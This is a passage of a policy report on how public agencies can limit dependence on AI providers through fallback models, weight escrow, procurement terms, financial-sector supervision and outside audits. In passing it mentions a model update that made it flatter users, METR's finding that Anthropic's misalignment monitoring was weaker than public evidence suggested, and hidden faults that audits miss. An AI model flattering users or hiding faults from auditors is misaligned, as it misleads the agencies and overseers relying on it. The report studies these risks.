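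A fallback may also resemble the model it replaces. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, which means training on another model's outputs, may explain Kimi K3's uneven results. If a Chinese developer trained its model on Claude's answers, an agency that switched to it from Claude would be safe from a dispute with Anthropic but might still see some of Claude's behavior in the new model.

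An agency can use its own records to check whether a fallback model shares its main model's failures. Suppose staff have kept 50 urgent letters that the main model missed over the past year. If the fallback finds 40 of them, it fails differently enough to be useful when the main model misbehaves. If it finds only five, the agency should treat it as protection against loss of access and rely on staff or simpler software for other failures.

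### Escrow and public models

Under an *escrow* arrangement, a provider would deposit a closed model's weights with a trusted third party, which would release them to customers if the provider went bankrupt or withdrew the model. Software buyers have long made similar arrangements for source code, but there seems to be no public example for a leading AI model. The Pentagon had something close to escrow, since Anthropic could not switch off the models it had handed over.

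Escrow would spare an agency most of the retesting, because the agency would keep using the same model with the same prompts. It would also keep the weights from the public. But besides the weights, the agency would need the provider's software for running the model and enough suitable chips. The contract would have to specify exactly which events release the weights. A government order against the provider could also bind the third party holding them, and each extra copy is another target for thieves. Escrow would not protect against an alignment failure in the model itself, because the weights would be identical.

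A public body can also build its own model. In 2025 two Swiss universities and the country's national supercomputing centre released Apertus, which they trained on public machines. As Mozilla notes, they published the training data and code as well as the weights, so outsiders can check what the model learned from, including whether it learned from other models' answers. No company can stop the consortium from producing a new version, though a cut in public funding could.

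The largest version of Apertus has 70 billion weights, a fortieth as many as Kimi K3. It is far less capable than the leading models, so its release added little to what an attacker could do. At 8 bits per weight it fits on a single H200 chip, so an essential standby would be cheap to run. An agency with 2,000 marked letters could test in a few days whether the model is good enough to find urgent ones.

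## Procurement rules and supervision of critical providers

A tested fallback protects only the agency that pays for it. Even if switching stays expensive, a government can protect many services at once by setting conditions when it buys AI, and regulators can do so by supervising the companies on which many services depend.

### Lock-in terms in American federal contracts

The main American purchasing rules are in the White House budget office's 2025 memorandum, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*. Since the end of September 2025, new and renewed federal AI contracts have had to include terms against lock-in. These can require the supplier to hand over its knowledge, make data and models portable, and give the agency rights to code the supplier writes under the contract. Agencies can also favour bidders that publish their prices and don't demand a minimum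 spend.

The provisions on testing may do more for safety. An agency must be able to check a system regularly, for example every quarter. It should use its own test data and keep them from the supplier, so that the supplier can't tune the model to pass. OMB also encourages agencies to make suppliers test each new version against agreed standards, or restore the old version if the new one fails. Such a clause could have protected the three offices in the earlier example from the over-agreeable update, but only if their standards had included a test for flattery.

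The rules have large gaps. They exclude national security systems, so they would not have covered Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks. They also exclude ordinary office software with AI features and AI that a contractor chooses to use in its own work, although many agencies could come to share a model through either. The rules also do not limit how many agencies can rely on one provider, so 100 agencies could all choose the same model.

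The memorandum also tells agencies to buy American AI where they can. This narrows their choice of open-weight fallbacks, because most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese.

### Assistants for a dollar

Shortly before those rules took effect, the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole government, arranged very low AI prices for agencies. GovExec (2025) reported in August that each agency could license ChatGPT Enterprise for a year for $1. Anthropic made a similar offer, and in September GSA (2025) announced that xAI's Grok would cost $0.42 per agency until March 2027, so an agency could license all three for $2.42.

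Nicolas Chaillan, a former chief software officer of the US Air Force, filed formal protests against the OpenAI and Anthropic agreements. According to Washington Technology's *Protest hits GSA’s $1-a-year agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2025), he argued that the agreements broke rules on security, pricing and competition and would cause lock-in. Chaillan had a commercial interest in the outcome because he runs Ask Sage, a company that helps organisations use AI, but his concern about lock-in fits what switching-cost theory predicts about early bargains.

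ChatGPT Enterprise is an assistant for staff, and OpenAI sells API access separately. Without an API, an agency can't easily run 2,000 marked letters through the model or send the same letters to a rival's model. Thousands of its employees could get used to one assistant while the agency has no evidence of how well another would do their work. FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026) called this "behavioral dependency". But an agency that has only the assistant has not built automated services on it, so it can remove the assistant quickly, as civilian agencies removed Claude in February 2026.

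GSA credits its AI agreements with saving about $1.4 billion and widening access for roughly 3.5 million federal employees. If GSA measured the savings against normal prices, the average of about $400 per employee is a rough guide to what agencies might have to pay when the offers end. In September 2026, GSA announced new ChatGPT terms that let agencies pay only for what they use, with no spending commitment. The agreement also includes GSA's own AI clauses, meant to safeguard government data. The pricing terms make it cheaper for agencies to switch providers, but their staff would still be used to ChatGPT.

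### Two suppliers or two contracts

The licence is a small part of the cost of adding a second supplier. Under OMB's rules, each AI system that runs as an information system for an agency needs its own security authorisation before use, and the agency has to test and monitor it.

There seem to be no published figures on what a second AI supplier costs a public body, but the imaginary agency with 30 workflows gives a rough idea. It uses provider A and is considering adding B. Preparing B's model costs £10,000 per workflow, plus £100,000 for accreditation. With reusable tests, each workflow takes a week to check, and checking all 30 twice a year costs £120,000 a year.

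| Arrangement | Set-up cost | Extra testing each year | Workflows that stop if A fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| B is under contract but unused | £0 | £0 | 30 |
| A and B run 15 workflows each | £250,000 | £0 | 15 |
| A and B both run all 30 | £400,000 | £120,000 | None, if B has the capacity |

The Pentagon held contracts with four companies but used only Claude on classified networks, which was close to relying on one provider for every workflow. If an agency instead splits 30 workflows evenly between two providers, losing one provider stops only 15 of them. The split adds no yearly testing because each workflow still has only one model to check, but the 15 that stop have no tested replacement. Running both models on every workflow provides one but doubles the testing, so an agency might do it only for its most urgent work.

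A government can split its work between two AI models more cheaply than a single agency can, because each agency has to test only one. Suppose ten agencies do similar work, and a central buyer assigns model A to five and model B to the other five. A fault in A then affects five agencies instead of ten, and if A fails, those five can borrow prompts and test cases from the agencies that use B. The main drawback is that five agencies get a model they might not have chosen.

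Using two models at once can also expose a fault that neither supplier has reported. Suppose a service receives 25,000 letters a day, sends a random 17,500 to model A and the rest to model B, and both normally flag 2% as urgent. If an update makes A flag only 1.5%, chance alone would produce a gap this large between the models on only about one day in 100. Staff can see the gap without labelling any letters themselves. A change in the letters, such as more eviction notices in winter, would affect both models and so not trigger a false alarm. The comparison would not reveal urgent letters that both models have always missed.

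### Suppliers that regulators supervise directly

A buyer can enforce only what is in its contract, but financial regulators in the EU and Britain can supervise some suppliers directly.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires a bank to make two checks before it hires a technology supplier for an important function. The bank must assess how hard the supplier would be to replace and whether it already depends on the same company for other services. It must also have an exit plan and test it. Financial firms keep registers of their technology contracts. The EU's three financial authorities collected these registers to identify critical suppliers, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). Public services have no equivalent record of which AI suppliers they depend on.

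In November 2025 the authorities designated 19 companies as critical, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, along with data-centre, network and financial technology companies. One criterion is whether customers have suitable alternatives, so high switching costs can help bring a supplier under supervision.

Under DORA, each designated supplier has a lead overseer that can demand information, carry out inspections, issue recommendations and, in some circumstances, impose fines. If the supplier ignores a recommendation, national regulators can, as a last resort, order financial firms to suspend or stop their use of the service. Such an order would itself suddenly cut many firms off from the service, so regulators may be reluctant to issue one against the most important suppliers.

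Britain's regime for "critical third parties" works similarly. The Treasury chooses the companies, and the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversee them. The regulators can gather information, assess resilience, and make and enforce special rules, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. In July 2026, the Treasury first designated the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. In November, it added BlackRock, Bloomberg and three other financial technology suppliers (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*).

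By early December 2026, neither regime had designated a specialist model developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Google trains its own models, but it was designated for its cloud business. At a conference in Paris on 2 December, European officials indicated that AI developers were likely to meet DORA's criteria in future, though there is no timetable. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, said that some developers had expressed interest in joining, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026).

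In Britain, Parliament's Treasury Committee recommended earlier in 2026 that the government designate both AI and cloud providers as critical (Financial Institutions News, 2026). HM Treasury (2024) expected each case to take about six months from the regulators' recommendation to a decision. Even if the regulators recommended a model provider now, supervision would probably not begin before mid-2027.

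### Supervising availability or behaviour

British oversight covers only the resilience of the services a company provides to financial firms, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). Resilience means the ability to withstand disruption and recover from it. If a model provider were designated a critical third party, oversight would clearly cover an outage that cut off hundreds of banks, but it might not cover an update that made the model agree with every loan officer, because the service would keep running.

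DORA gives regulators a little more room because it lists the quality of a supplier's service, alongside security and availability, among the things an overseer must assess. A regulator could argue that a model that gives worse answers provides a lower-quality service. But neither regime seems to have a test for flattery, deception or recklessness.

For now, customers have to do most of the checking. In November 2026 the European Central Bank advised financial institutions to map their dependence on AI and cloud providers, arrange fallbacks across several providers and regions, and monitor their models more closely, according to Paperjam's *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l’IA*. A bank can monitor a model by testing its answers, but it can't inspect how the provider trained it.

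Both regimes are also limited to the financial sector. A hospital may benefit if Amazon improves its cloud to satisfy the banks' regulators, but those regulators do not check whether the hospital could cope without that cloud.

### How much outside reviewers can establish

A few outside reviewers have looked more closely at model behaviour. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that its models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, examined the argument using unpublished material from the company. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim. METR (2026) also published an updated review in anticipation of expected changes to Anthropic's report.

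In October METR published a review of another claim by Anthropic, that as of July the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that this was true, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

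The October review shows why an auditor needs access to private records, since the public evidence made the monitoring look better than METR came to think it was. This kind of assurance is also temporary, because if the risk is low only while models can't do enough harm, a more capable model needs a new review. METR was looking for catastrophic risks, but a benefits agency also needs to know whether a model will overlook an urgent letter, which a model could do often without posing any risk of catastrophe.

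On 3 December 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Reuters reported the dates in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before they know which standards to apply.

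The commitments are voluntary, and a company that hires its own auditor can choose one that is easy to satisfy. The value of the commitments to public services will depend on what the auditors can see, whether they test ordinary behaviour as well as catastrophic risks, and whether deployers can read the results. A public buyer could make access to the results a condition of its contracts.

### A few supervised providers or many

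If good auditors are scarce, a government might prefer a few providers that the auditors know well. The earlier comparison of one reliable provider with five weaker ones treated each provider's failure rate as fixed, but auditing can change it.

Suppose auditors divide 30 months of work equally among the providers. Each provider has a 10% chance of a serious hidden fault, independently of the others, and each month of auditing has a 20% chance of finding a fault that is still there. Providers repair every fault the auditors find. The table gives the expected harm on the squared measure, where a fault that reaches every service scores 1.

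| Equal providers | Months of auditing each | Harm if audits can find any fault | Harm if audits can never find half of faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 0.0001 | 0.0501 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.0037 | 0.0205 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.0075 | 0.0127 |

A single closely watched provider is safest if enough auditing will find any fault. But it is the least safe option if half of all faults escape every audit, because auditors find little in the extra months they spend on it, and each fault that remains reaches everyone.

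Relying on a few supervised providers makes most sense when the risk is an outage, because engineers know how to test backup systems and rehearse a recovery. It is harder to justify for alignment failures, because auditors may have no test for them, just as OpenAI had none for GPT-4o's flattery.

Supervision may also increase concentration. The FCA stresses that designation is not authorisation, but a cautious official could still treat it as an endorsement and avoid smaller providers. British regulators are consulting until 19 January 2027 on how to recover the cost of supervision, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026). A fee that rose with the number of services relying on a provider would make the most widely shared providers pay for some of the risk they create, though they might pass the cost on to customers.

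The advantage of ten providers also depends on their hidden faults being different. If every provider had the same undetectable faults, those faults alone would cause an expected harm of 0.05 however many providers there were, and only better tests could reduce that harm.
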